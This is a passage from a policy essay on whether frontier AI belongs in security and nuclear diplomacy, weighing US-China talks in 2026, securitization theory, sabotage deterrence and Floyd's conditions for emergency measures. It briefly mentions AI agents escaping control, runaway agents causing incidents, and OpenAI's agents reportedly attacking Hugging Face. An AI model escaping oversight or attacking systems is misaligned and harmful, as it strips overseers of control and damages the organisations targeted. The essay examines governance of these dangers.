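Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang tried to measure such differences in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, a preprint from January 2026. They recorded which terms appeared together within a moving 15-word window in the American, European and Chinese policy texts of 2023 to 2025. They then scored each pair of terms, with 0 meaning that the two appear together only as often as chance would predict and 1 meaning that they always appear together. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so they used it as the counterpart of the English "safety".

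| | Words most closely tied to "safety" | What the rules mainly govern, on Guo and Zhang's reading |
|---|---|---|
| EU | health (0.52), security (0.32) | A product that needs certification |
| United States | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | A system whose performance each sector manages |
| China | stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | A service that generates content |

Guo and Zhang conclude that European, American and Chinese officials use the same vocabulary for different things. On AI safety, European officials ask whether a product respects health and rights, American officials whether a system might fail, and Chinese officials whether a service might disturb social order. If Guo and Zhang are right, a promise about "AI safety" in a joint text could commit each side to something different.

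The American result is fragile because its two strongest associations, with "robustness" and "reliability", seem to rest on one mention each. A 15-word window sliding through a text captures a single mention 15 times, and each of these words appeared in exactly 15 windows. The European link with health is much firmer, since the word appeared in 975 windows, which implies at least 65 mentions. The Chinese link with stability rests on about nine mentions, nearly all close to *anquan*.

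Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts show how governments intend to govern, and that enforcement may differ. The American texts they studied include Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked, and the study period ended before the events of 2026.

More importantly, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells start from the claim that all three governments have already securitized AI, and their method doesn't test it. The measures they describe are mostly ordinary administration, such as certificates, technical documents and registration. They note that even Biden's requirement for developers to report their training and test results would be normal practice in aviation or pharmaceuticals. A government can believe that a technology is dangerous and still regulate it as it regulates aircraft.

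### Britain and the European Union

Britain has changed its language on AI more than its institutions. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted the institute's focus towards crime and national security. That month Britain declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, partly because it wanted more in the text about national security. But the institute is still part of the science ministry, and it tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic says the institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

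The EU has gone the least far. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a regulatory term. An essay in China-US Focus suggests that this language still grew out of rivalry, because the United States and Europe wanted a common position on AI as competition with China intensified. However, CERRE reports that EU member states differ on whether China is a threat, while Washington is far more willing to treat it as one openly.

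EU texts also understate what European governments do. The AI Act does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, because the member states keep those powers. This probably explains some of the calm tone Guo and Zhang found. Chatham House expects that a boom in defence AI and a growing push for technological sovereignty will securitize the race further.

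### How far each government has gone

| | Language | Institutions | Exceptional measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National security and rivalry, with older texts split between threat and risk | The NSA sets the threshold for testing, and the intelligence chief coordinates policy | Chip bans with paid exemptions, and an 18-day suspension |
| China | Part of a doctrine that covers almost everything, with risk language in technical texts | Mainly civilian regulators under close party control | Hard to tell apart from ordinary rule |
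| Britain | Moving from safety towards security | A civilian institute with voluntary testing | None comparable |
| EU | Health, rights and systemic risk | Civilian regulators, with security left to member states | None comparable |

Securitization of frontier AI is most advanced in the United States, though it is incomplete even there. Security agencies routinely treat frontier AI as a security matter, but the government imposes exceptional measures abruptly and then bargains over them. China certainly treats AI as a security matter too, but the evidence concerns social order and technological self-reliance much more than the danger that a rival will build superintelligence. Neither text study covers Russia or France, which would also take part in talks among the five nuclear powers.

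The main reply's premise is therefore sound only in a limited form. Leaving frontier AI out of nuclear talks would not keep security agencies away from it in the United States, where the NSA's role already rests on a domestic order. But there may still be something to lose, since civilian bodies do much of the work in all four places, and Britain and the EU have so far avoided emergency measures. If nuclear officials took the lead on general-purpose AI, Britain and the EU might have more to lose than the United States.

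## Would keeping AI out of security talks leave the race unmanaged?

American security agencies will go on testing frontier AI whether or not it appears on a nuclear agenda, but that is no reason in itself to put it there. Supporters of security talks need a longer argument:

1. Companies and states are already racing to build stronger AI, and will carry on whatever diplomats discuss.
2. Only states can restrain that race.
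3. Rival states restrain each other through security talks.
4. Governments that keep AI out of those talks therefore give up restraint they could have had.

Restraint could mean that two governments agree to bar software from launching missiles, to test models before release, or to slow the development of stronger ones. Only a slowdown would restrain the race itself, because an army can keep humans in charge of its weapons while its country develops AI as fast as it can. None of the published results of American-Chinese talks includes a slowdown.

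### Could anyone else slow the race?

American companies are racing each other, but there is little evidence that China is trying to beat them to superintelligence. If the race is mostly American, Congress could slow it without Beijing's help. In late November 2026, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than people.

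Trump's officials reject a unilateral pause because other countries would carry on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks with China, argues that American laboratories need their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using. Yet he also thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right about chips, Washington could probably pause briefly and keep its lead without asking Beijing for anything, although Chinese models have trailed American ones by much less than Chinese chips have trailed American chips.

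Companies can also hold back. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution essay, recounts Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos to the public because the model had found previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic shared it with organisations that wanted to strengthen their defences, a group that has since grown to 150 in 15 countries. None is Chinese, and Dario Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. Anthropic kept building, and two months later it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards. None of this gave Chinese laboratories a reason to hold back too. So the claim that only states can restrain the race is roughly right across borders, but within one country a company or a legislature can do a good deal alone.

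### What the talks have produced

| Meeting | Who led on AI | Result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department; Chinese foreign policy officials | An exchange of views | Any joint text |
| Lima, November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Other weapons, and frontier models |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi | A plan for a dialogue | Its agenda and members |
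| Washington, September 2026 | US Treasury; Chinese trade negotiators | A standing dialogue and an incident channel | Which incidents count |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions, by the American account | Any written pledge |

The Geneva meeting took place six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold it. MacCarthy and Schonander blame its failure on mismatched delegations. Washington sent technical experts, Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. But China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator also took part in a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Geopolitechs thinks China hoped the dialogue would help steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had, while the Americans wanted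 a specialised channel for managing risks.

Biden and Xi pledged in Lima on 16 November 2024 to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a year and a day after they had agreed to start talking about AI. That was a long time to take over one sentence on which they hardly disagreed, since the United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

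Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent described the aim as a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", and China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that there would be an intergovernmental dialogue. The leaders also agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The term "strategic stability" comes from nuclear diplomacy, but both governments now use it for their relations as a whole, including trade.

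In early September, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Bessent would lead the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. The talks took place that month, but as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent's counterpart was Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator.

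Days later, at the White House, Trump and Xi agreed on a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump has renamed AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, and his officials announced that both sides would use the new term. The Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls the talks the "AI Dialogue", so the American name does not mean that they cover only superintelligence in the usual sense.

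Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, which some commentators have compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The 1963 American-Soviet hotline agreement, by contrast, had an annex that specified the cable route, the teleprinters and the encoding machines.

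In a speech on 10 November 2026, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also suggested protocols for dealing with AI agents that escape control, and for keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities away from non-state groups. These are dangers of frontier AI in general, so the agenda is closer to the broad proposal than to the narrow one about nuclear command. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

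The day after the hour-long Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first promise covers every such decision, while the second covers only large operations. Both are weaker than the Lima pledge, which requires human control of nuclear use, because an officer who approves 200 targets in a minute without reading the list is "involved" but not in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's advice unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make.

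Only the American side has described the pledge in these terms. VOA reported that no written statement issued after the talks included the pledge. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi wanted AI always to "remain under human control", but it did not mention weapons or the dialogue due to meet that month. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

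### Does restraint need a security venue?

The claim that rivals restrain each other through security talks fits the Cold War well but the AI talks of 2026 badly. American and Soviet delegates to a disarmament conference in Geneva signed the 1963 hotline agreement, and military and diplomatic officials negotiated the 1972 limits on missile defence. In the AI talks, finance and trade officials prepared the incident channel, while the P5 process, where nuclear officials meet, has produced no visible result on AI.

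That comparison is a little unfair to the P5 process, which has had to operate while its three Western members arm a country at war with Russia. Two presidents have also taken a personal interest in the American-Chinese channel, and that may explain its progress better than the kind of official they sent. Still, the comparison is enough to refute the strong claim that rivals can agree on AI only in security venues.

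Some kinds of restraint do need security officials. Bessent can announce that soldiers will stay involved in military decisions, but neither he nor He Lifeng writes his country's military rules. If the two governments want to turn the Shenzhen pledge into something a commander must follow, their defence ministries will have to define a "major" operation and what an officer must do before approving one. An incident alert needs cyber agencies to work out within hours whether an attack came from a runaway agent, a criminal or the other government. Test methods don't need soldiers or spies, although in the United States the National Security Agency now helps run the testing.

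A slowdown would need another set of officials. To check that nobody was training a much larger model than agreed, governments would need access to companies' data centres and records, and legal power over the companies. Few nuclear diplomats have experience with either, though arms control inspectors are used to counting things the other side wants to hide.

*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from the New York-based Asia Society, argues that leaders' support without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds "produces a channel rather than a process". This argument applies whichever ministry is in charge, since a defence ministry without AI testers would do no better than a finance ministry without them. Officials and outsiders also have other ways to build this expertise. AI was on the planned agenda for an August 2026 semi-official dialogue in Beijing, which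 brings together Chinese agencies and American participants including the Asia Society, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

But the Treasury's lead offers critics of securitization only limited reassurance. If issues become security matters through daily practice, as Bigo argued, an emergency line for reporting dangerous machines could securitize AI even though a finance minister set it up. The Treasury could also lose the lead, now that Trump has put his intelligence chief in charge of the Super Intelligence Force at home.

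### What would silence cost?

American analysts disagree about what the dialogue is for, and what would be lost without it depends on who is right. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a way to manage crises, with red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations, autonomous military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think both expect too much. They want technical experts to meet regularly and compare how they find and fix particular dangers, without either side making its precautions conditional on the other's. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

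MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the Lima pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. They argue that each government already thought this wise, so the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If that is right, both armies would have behaved the same way without the talks. This weakens the argument that keeping AI out of security talks means losing restraint, because the pledge is that argument's best example so far.

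The pledge may still have been useful, because what a government does depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Under Katzke and Futerman's original payoffs, a state holds back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is above 11%, so talks that raised its estimate from 50% to 60% would not change its decision. Once officials describe defeat as the end of the nation, the threshold rises to 58%, and the same talks would lead the state to wait instead of race.

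So on these illustrative numbers, talks are most valuable when governments are already frightened, the condition that securitization critics fear the security frame will create. But a government that meant to race would also make promises, so a promise should change the other side's estimate only if it requires some sacrifice or others can check it. A promise to test models before release is partly open to checking, since outsiders can probe any model on sale, but nobody outside a command bunker can easily check whether a human makes the decisions there.

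If the two governments did not talk about AI, they would also lose the incident channel, their quickest way to explain an accident like the Hugging Face attack. This seems the strongest part of the reply, but it is an argument for a telephone line and people who can answer it, which do not require adding AI to the agenda of nuclear talks.

### Could talks make the rivalry less of a security matter?

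Supporters of talks can draw a more ambitious argument from Wæver's view that détente took away some of the communist governments' excuses for repression. In its 1970 treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, for example, West Germany accepted the post-war borders, which weakened the claim that it was plotting to recover lost territory. At Helsinki in 1975, governments from both blocs signed promises on human rights and family contacts, and dissidents then pressed their rulers to keep them. On this view, negotiating with a rival about security can lead both sides to treat fewer things as security matters.

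The hope for AI is that regular contact would make warnings about the other side less convincing at home. The Chinese participant in Shanghai who complained that American race talk hurt advocates of safety rules would presumably find it easier to argue for such rules while officials from both countries were comparing tests. There are some signs of milder language, as Legis1 reports that neither the Trump administration's National Security Strategy nor its National Defense Strategy explicitly identifies China as a competitor. But both documents predate the Beijing summit, so the milder language may have made the talks possible rather than resulted from them.

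Rhetoric has softened more than policy. Four weeks after the Beijing summit, Washington ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from Fable 5. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department again restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres whose computing power Chinese companies can rent.

Some of what governments did in the name of security grew during détente. East Germany's secret police expanded from about 45,000 full-time staff in the early 1970s to about 80,000 a decade later, partly because more contact with Westerners meant more people to watch. An AI dialogue could similarly produce friendlier speeches while each government hires more people to spy on the other's laboratories. Wæver would probably reply that by 1989, although the secret police was larger than ever, party leaders could no longer persuade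 anyone, perhaps including themselves, that protesters threatened the state's survival. But if a similar change took 20 years, it would come too late for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few.

Détente also made ordinary life less of a security matter while missiles stayed on the security agenda. That suggests armed forces could discuss AI weapons while the two governments agree to treat research exchanges and commercial models as normal business. The talks of 2026 have not attempted this. The American side treats commercial models as the main danger, and Triolo calls access for Chinese institutions to the strongest American models "politically radioactive".

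Each side's public can also take an offer to talk as a sign of fear, which gives them a reason to race harder. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed before the September summit that Washington wanted AI talks because it was losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

### When AI gets tied to other disputes

Contrary to Wæver's hope, Rand fears, in a piece published by the Carnegie Endowment, that disputes diplomats already cannot settle will block progress on AI. Her example is Russia, which has repeatedly refused arms control negotiations with the United States during the war in Ukraine, arguing that it cannot separate issues that are integral to strategic stability. Many participants at a nuclear meeting in Geneva in July 2024 hoped instead that a common interest in controlling AI would revive talks that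 had stalled on everything else.

American-Chinese relations in 2024 offer a small test. Four months after China suspended its arms control consultations with Washington, Xi still endorsed human control of nuclear weapons. AI had a separate track that the suspension did not affect, and he might not have made the endorsement if the subject had been part of the suspended talks.

Keeping AI separate from other disputes is harder when "strategic stability" is defined broadly. After the Shenzhen meeting, Wu Xinbo, a dean at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Taiwan bears directly on strategic stability between China and the United States. The conservative Heritage Foundation (2026) has urged Trump not to use arms sales to Taiwan as leverage in any negotiation with Beijing. If China brought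 Taiwan into talks on AI incidents and Washington followed that advice, the talks could stop over a dispute unrelated to AI.

Calling talks civilian gives them only limited protection from political disputes. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several military talks and suspended talks on climate change. If Geopolitechs is right that China sees the AI dialogue as something like the old climate dialogues, a civilian AI forum could be suspended in the same way.

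Trade brings its own disputes. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the chip rules of 16 November, and a Chinese trade expert told Global Times that Washington must take concrete steps to deal with the friction it had caused. The summit went ahead, but the disagreement over chips remained. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought the two sides could more easily make progress on farm goods than on AI and chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

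MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, open-source models and access to American models out of the AI talks. They reject any trade of chips for safety measures, and they expect Beijing to see pressure on its open-source models as an attempt to hold back its industry. McGuire, who wants tougher export controls, agrees that the safety talks should not cover them.

But linking issues can also make agreement possible. Suppose Washington values Chinese limits on risky models at 5 and would lose 3 by selling more chips, while Beijing values the chips at 6 and would lose 4 by accepting the limits. Neither would make its concession alone, but a swap leaves each better off by 2. If Beijing also demands an end to arms sales to Taiwan, which Washington counts as a loss of 10, Washington would end up 8 worse off and refuse the whole deal.

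A slowdown is harder to negotiate than modest technical exchanges. Governments may adopt similar tests without a bargain, but a state that believes it is ahead will want something in return for slowing down, and its rival would probably have to offer concessions on trade, chips or missiles. Keeping AI separate from every other dispute protects the talks but limits them to steps that each side would take anyway.

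### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose managing the race by threat instead of by agreement. They expect any state that bids for superintelligence to provoke sabotage by rivals who fear permanent defeat, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin with spying, then covertly interfere with training, then launch cyberattacks, and could finally bomb data centres. Because each side could stop the other, neither would gain by rushing. Diplomats would still be needed, since each government would have to explain in advance which acts would provoke which responses. The plan clearly illustrates what securitization critics fear. It turns a company's data centre into a military target, requires intelligence agencies to watch private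 laboratories constantly, and gives those laboratories a strong reason to hide. A mistaken report about one training run could start a war. Critics can also point out that Wang ran Scale AI when it placed the "AI War" advertisement. Supporters can reply that frightened governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes about it, and that rivals who understand each other's limits are safer than rivals who have to guess. Futerman cannot reject this entirely, since the bargain he sketched against superintelligence also relied on an implicit threat of force.

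## Are there other frames and venues that avoid both dangers?

Sabotage would restrain a rival, but it would also cause nearly everything that securitization critics fear. Other proposals try to restrain rivals without those harms, either by describing frontier AI differently or by moving some of the discussion out of security venues. To improve on security talks, an alternative has to keep control of AI out of military hands, limit secrecy and avoid speeding up the race. It also has to give rival states some way to restrain each other, because a harmless proposal that restrains nobody doesn't weaken the case for security talks.

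### Treating AI as a risk

Olaf Corry coined the term "riskification". His *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) uses "threat" for a direct cause of harm and "risk" for the conditions that make harm possible. A government can try to defeat a threat, but it can only manage a risk by changing those conditions, and its precautions may have to last indefinitely. Corry applied the distinction mainly to climate change, to question scholars who thought governments had securitized it.

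Suppose an AI model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid. An official who sees a threat will worry that a foreign agency might use the model, and will try to keep it away from foreigners. An official who sees a risk will want models tested and software repaired, whoever the attacker might be. In ordinary politics, a legislature would weigh the cost of repairing the grid against spending on schools, whereas risk managers tend to set a safety margin before they bargain.

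Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that risk language supports more lasting cooperation than threat language. Following Corry, they argue that it lets officials act without showing that survival is at stake, bring in social and economic concerns, and plan for the long term without waiting for an emergency. This sounds right, since Beijing can discuss a risk with Washington without first agreeing that China is the danger. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed the wording of American texts and did not measure whether agreements in risk language last longer, so their conclusion is only a reasonable inference.

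The US-China talks of 2026 offer some support for riskification. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used risk language when he spoke of best practices and comparing test methods, and the two governments kept talking while they quarrelled over chips. But they have not agreed to build anything more slowly. Riskification is a weak means of restraint here because a regulator can impose a safety margin on companies at home but not on a rival state.

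Climate politics also suggests that risk language may depend on alarm. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), a study of global climate debates, found that apocalyptic images rarely led to exceptional measures. They led to routine risk management, which the study argues depends on the images for its legitimacy. People can therefore talk about catastrophe without handing power to the military. But replacing talk of catastrophe with talk of risk may be difficult, because officials who manage AI risks may need warnings of catastrophe to justify their budgets.

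Risk language has also helped to justify a war. The security scholar Paul Roe, writing in the symposium *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022), recalls that the American and British governments gave two kinds of reason for invading Iraq in 2003. They said that Saddam Hussein's future weapons threatened his neighbours, and that such weapons might someday reach terrorists. The second reason was a claim about risk, because the attackers and the date were unknown.

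Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that risk management, even without war, can leave people with a permanent, diffuse sense of insecurity and encourage them to police themselves. It also does not guarantee civilian control or openness. Donald Trump's order of June 2026 set up pre-release testing in line with riskification, but put the National Security Agency in charge of the threshold and kept the test secret. Whether riskification avoids the harms of securitization depends mostly on who runs the tests and whether they publish the results.

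### Speaking for humanity

Futerman and Sears wanted to keep the language of survival but apply it to everyone. People already do this in different ways. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class that statement as threat language, and the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of senior scientists in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, as risk language. The Dialogues' statements also warned of catastrophe for humanity, but they proposed research and international governance and did not call for emergency powers.

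Humanity has no government, so somebody has to speak for it. Hobson and Corry point out that people who claimed to speak for humanity or civilisation have often left some people out, including those whom colonisers classed as "savages". They also object that talk of a single endangered humanity hides how unequally people create danger and suffer from it. The inequality is easy to see with AI, since a few companies in a few countries build the strongest systems and most of the world has no say in how they do it.

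Hobson and Corry worry more about combining risk with security. A government can stop treating a particular threat as an emergency once it has gone, but risks are everywhere. Officials who apply emergency powers to anything that might one day endanger the species have no obvious place to stop. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", a 2019 argument that some future invention might let small groups destroy civilisation. Hobson and Corry read it as leading to surveillance of the whole planet and pre-emptive policing. They fear that protecting humanity would in practice fall to "a global security elite" acting through existing hierarchies.

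They also doubt that security can be separated from the state. Modern ideas of national security took shape around 1940, along with institutions built for sovereignty and emergency, and people who apply those ideas to the planet may bring the institutions with them. A body set up to stop dangerous AI anywhere would need somebody to search data centres and punish those who refused, and the states with the largest armed forces are best able to do that.

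The heads of two AI companies briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, a small indication of who might speak in such venues. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. A year earlier, Anthropic had stopped serving businesses with majority Chinese ownership. That policy is compatible with Amodei's warning, because someone can fear for humanity and still distrust a particular government, but together they show how easily one speaker can hold both frames.

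The strongest dissent came from Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. According to dpa-AFX, he told the Council that he worried less about powerful AI than about how few companies and countries controlled it. He also rejected "fear-based narratives". Hugging Face's business depends on sharing models openly, so he had an interest in this conclusion, but Hobson and Corry reach a similar one without that commercial interest.

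Neither he nor they offer another way to restrain a state that builds something dangerous. Hobson and Corry mainly pose questions, and their 2023 article doesn't show that an appeal to humanity has yet given any elite new powers over AI. Their criticism is a reason to design an international body carefully, but it doesn't show that states would be safer without one.

The choice between nation and humanity may also matter less than it seems. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that the effect depends more on what governments fear and what they do about it. If the United States made companies guard their models' weights only to keep them from China, the same security would also keep them from terrorists, which would help everyone. If Washington demanded safeguards against AI-designed germs to protect Americans, Europeans would benefit too. A government could also race in humanity's name. Aschenbrenner,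 for example, wants an American lead partly to protect all of mankind.

### Conditions for a justified emergency

Rita Floyd, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, accepts that exceptional measures are sometimes right, as in a deadly pandemic, and asks when they are. She takes her method from the just war tradition, the long debate about when states may go to war and how they must fight. Her theory sets five conditions for starting a securitization, three for carrying it out and three for ending it.

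Floyd's conditions apply to particular measures, so it helps to test two. One is a secret national project to build superintelligence before China does, like the one Aschenbrenner forecasts. The other is a joint American-Chinese limit on the largest training runs, enforced by inspectors. The limit would also be an exceptional measure. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think governments probably could not register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability unless they had securitized AI first.

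| Floyd's condition | National project to beat China | Joint limit with inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| There is a real threat to survival, and it is likely enough | Doubtful, since China does not clearly seek superintelligence | Disputed, since experts disagree about the danger of losing control |
| The thing protected meets basic human needs | A democracy can qualify | Human beings always qualify |
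| Leaders sincerely mean to protect it | Doubtful if they also want dominance | Doubtful if one side mainly wants to slow the other |
| The expected good outweighs the expected harm | Must count the danger of war and of losing control | Must count delayed benefits and intrusive inspections |
| It has better prospects than gentler options | Weak if it provokes the race it is meant to win | Plausible, because domestic rules cannot bind a rival |
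| The measures address only that threat | Hard, since the technology has so many uses | Easier if only the largest runs are covered |
| The measures work and do the least possible harm | Haste adds to the danger | Depends on whether inspectors can find hidden training |
| The measures respect basic human rights | Vetting and secrecy put pressure on researchers | Inspectors would need limits on what they could see |

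The joint limit does better, mainly because its purpose is to reduce a danger both states share. But neither clearly meets Floyd's conditions, and Floyd and colleagues show that this is typical. Her conditions are strict because she wants fewer securitizations, and she accepts that no real case may ever have met them all.

Under Floyd's fourth condition, the only good that counts is protection from the declared threat. A government that defends a crash programme as a matter of survival must count every harm it would do, but not the jobs, revenue or prestige it would bring. Much of the American case for leading the world in AI would therefore not count. Trump's willingness to let Nvidia sell chips to China for a share of the revenue would also make it hard to claim that the chip controls serve only to protect the country.

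Floyd's second condition creates a diplomatic problem. She holds that, among states, only democracies can be worth protecting by exceptional means, because only they meet the human need for autonomy. On that view, Beijing could justify emergency measures to defend the Chinese people, since human beings matter in themselves, but not to defend its system of government. Chinese negotiators would hardly accept a test their state fails by definition. Rivals who wanted to use Floyd's conditions jointly would have to name people, not states, as what they were protecting.

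The most contested condition is that the threat must be real. Wæver's theory leaves aside whether a threat is real, while Floyd thinks only a real one can excuse breaking the rules. Rataj replies, in a thesis on Floyd's theory, that judging a threat means judging a rival's capabilities and intentions, both of which are very uncertain. Frontier AI makes the problem worse because officials also have to judge systems that nobody has built yet, whereas the analysts who believed in the missile gap were counting physical objects.

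The 18-day suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, an actual exceptional measure, does poorly on Floyd's conditions for conduct, which require a measure to be effective and to do as little harm as possible. If weaker models could find the same software flaws, as Anthropic claims, the order achieved little, and every user lost access. The suspension does better on her conditions for ending a measure. Floyd requires governments to stop once the danger has passed, ideally in public, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls in under three weeks. She would also want repairs that make a repeat less likely, such as the clear legal rules Anthropic called for.

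Larger measures would be harder to end. The dangers of AI will not disappear on a particular day, so a government that followed Floyd's timing rule might never have to stop. The criminologist Ian Loader, one of the critics in the symposium, adds that emergencies seldom leave politics unchanged, because officials find new uses for the powers they gained. Floyd's last condition, on repairs, is meant to deal with this, but it is a demanding one for the officials who hold those powers.

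Loader also doubts that officials would use the theory. They often deny that they are securitizing anything, and people who believe there is no time to lose will not stop to work through its eight conditions. He would put more effort into making ordinary politics able to handle danger. He gives a small example from Copenhagen, where local authorities drew on the city's tradition of openness to transform concrete blocks installed to protect against terrorists. For AI, this approach would mean laws and civilian agencies strong enough to make emergency orders unnecessary.

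Floyd's 2019 conditions say when a government may securitize. In a later chapter, *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, she argues that a government is obliged to securitize only after it has tried gentler measures at least once and they have failed. Congress has not passed a broad law on AI, so the American government can hardly claim that ordinary politics has failed. Floyd makes an exception when the evidence already shows that gentler measures would not work, as when missiles are in the air and it is too late for diplomacy. People who expect superintelligence within a few years believe they are close to that position, but they would need evidence that ordinary regulation cannot work in time, not just a forecast that it might be too slow.

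Floyd's theory does not settle whether AI belongs on a nuclear agenda, because a routine meeting breaks no rules and needs no special justification. It is more useful for judging the measures the meeting goes on to approve, but even there it has a gap, which the lawyer Fiona de Londras identified from her work on counterterrorism. She describes how the Security Council has organised rules and institutions that reach into national law. Many fall short of emergency measures, yet they still change people's rights and are often of doubtful value. Floyd conceded the point and thinks such measures need their own ethics. AI talks among great powers would probably produce similar measures, such as reporting duties and shared watchlists, which Floyd's conditions would not cover.

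### Dividing the subject between venues

The fourth alternative keeps the existing language but divides the work between forums. Nuclear officials would discuss AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, while civilian ministries, safety institutes or the United Nations would take general-purpose AI. Rand also wants a separate forum for technical reasons, since nuclear diplomats may know nothing about AI and closed meetings exclude the people who do. She suggests modeling it on the group of government experts on autonomous weapons, which meets under a treaty on conventional arms, and passing the new forum's findings to nuclear diplomats later. But when she wrote in 2024, the autonomous weapons group had still not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, so a specialist forum can stall too.

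The United Nations already draws a similar line between civilian and military AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to the non-military domain. The panel summarises the evidence each year without recommending policies. The Dialogue gives every government a place to discuss rules, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both are more open than nuclear talks, but neither can compel a state to act.

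The Security Council has also taken up AI. At its first meeting on the subject, in July 2023, China said AI must not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all and preferred specialist forums. Brazil came closest to the securitization objection. It warned against concentrating discussion of a mainly civilian technology in the Council and preferred the General Assembly because every state has a seat there.

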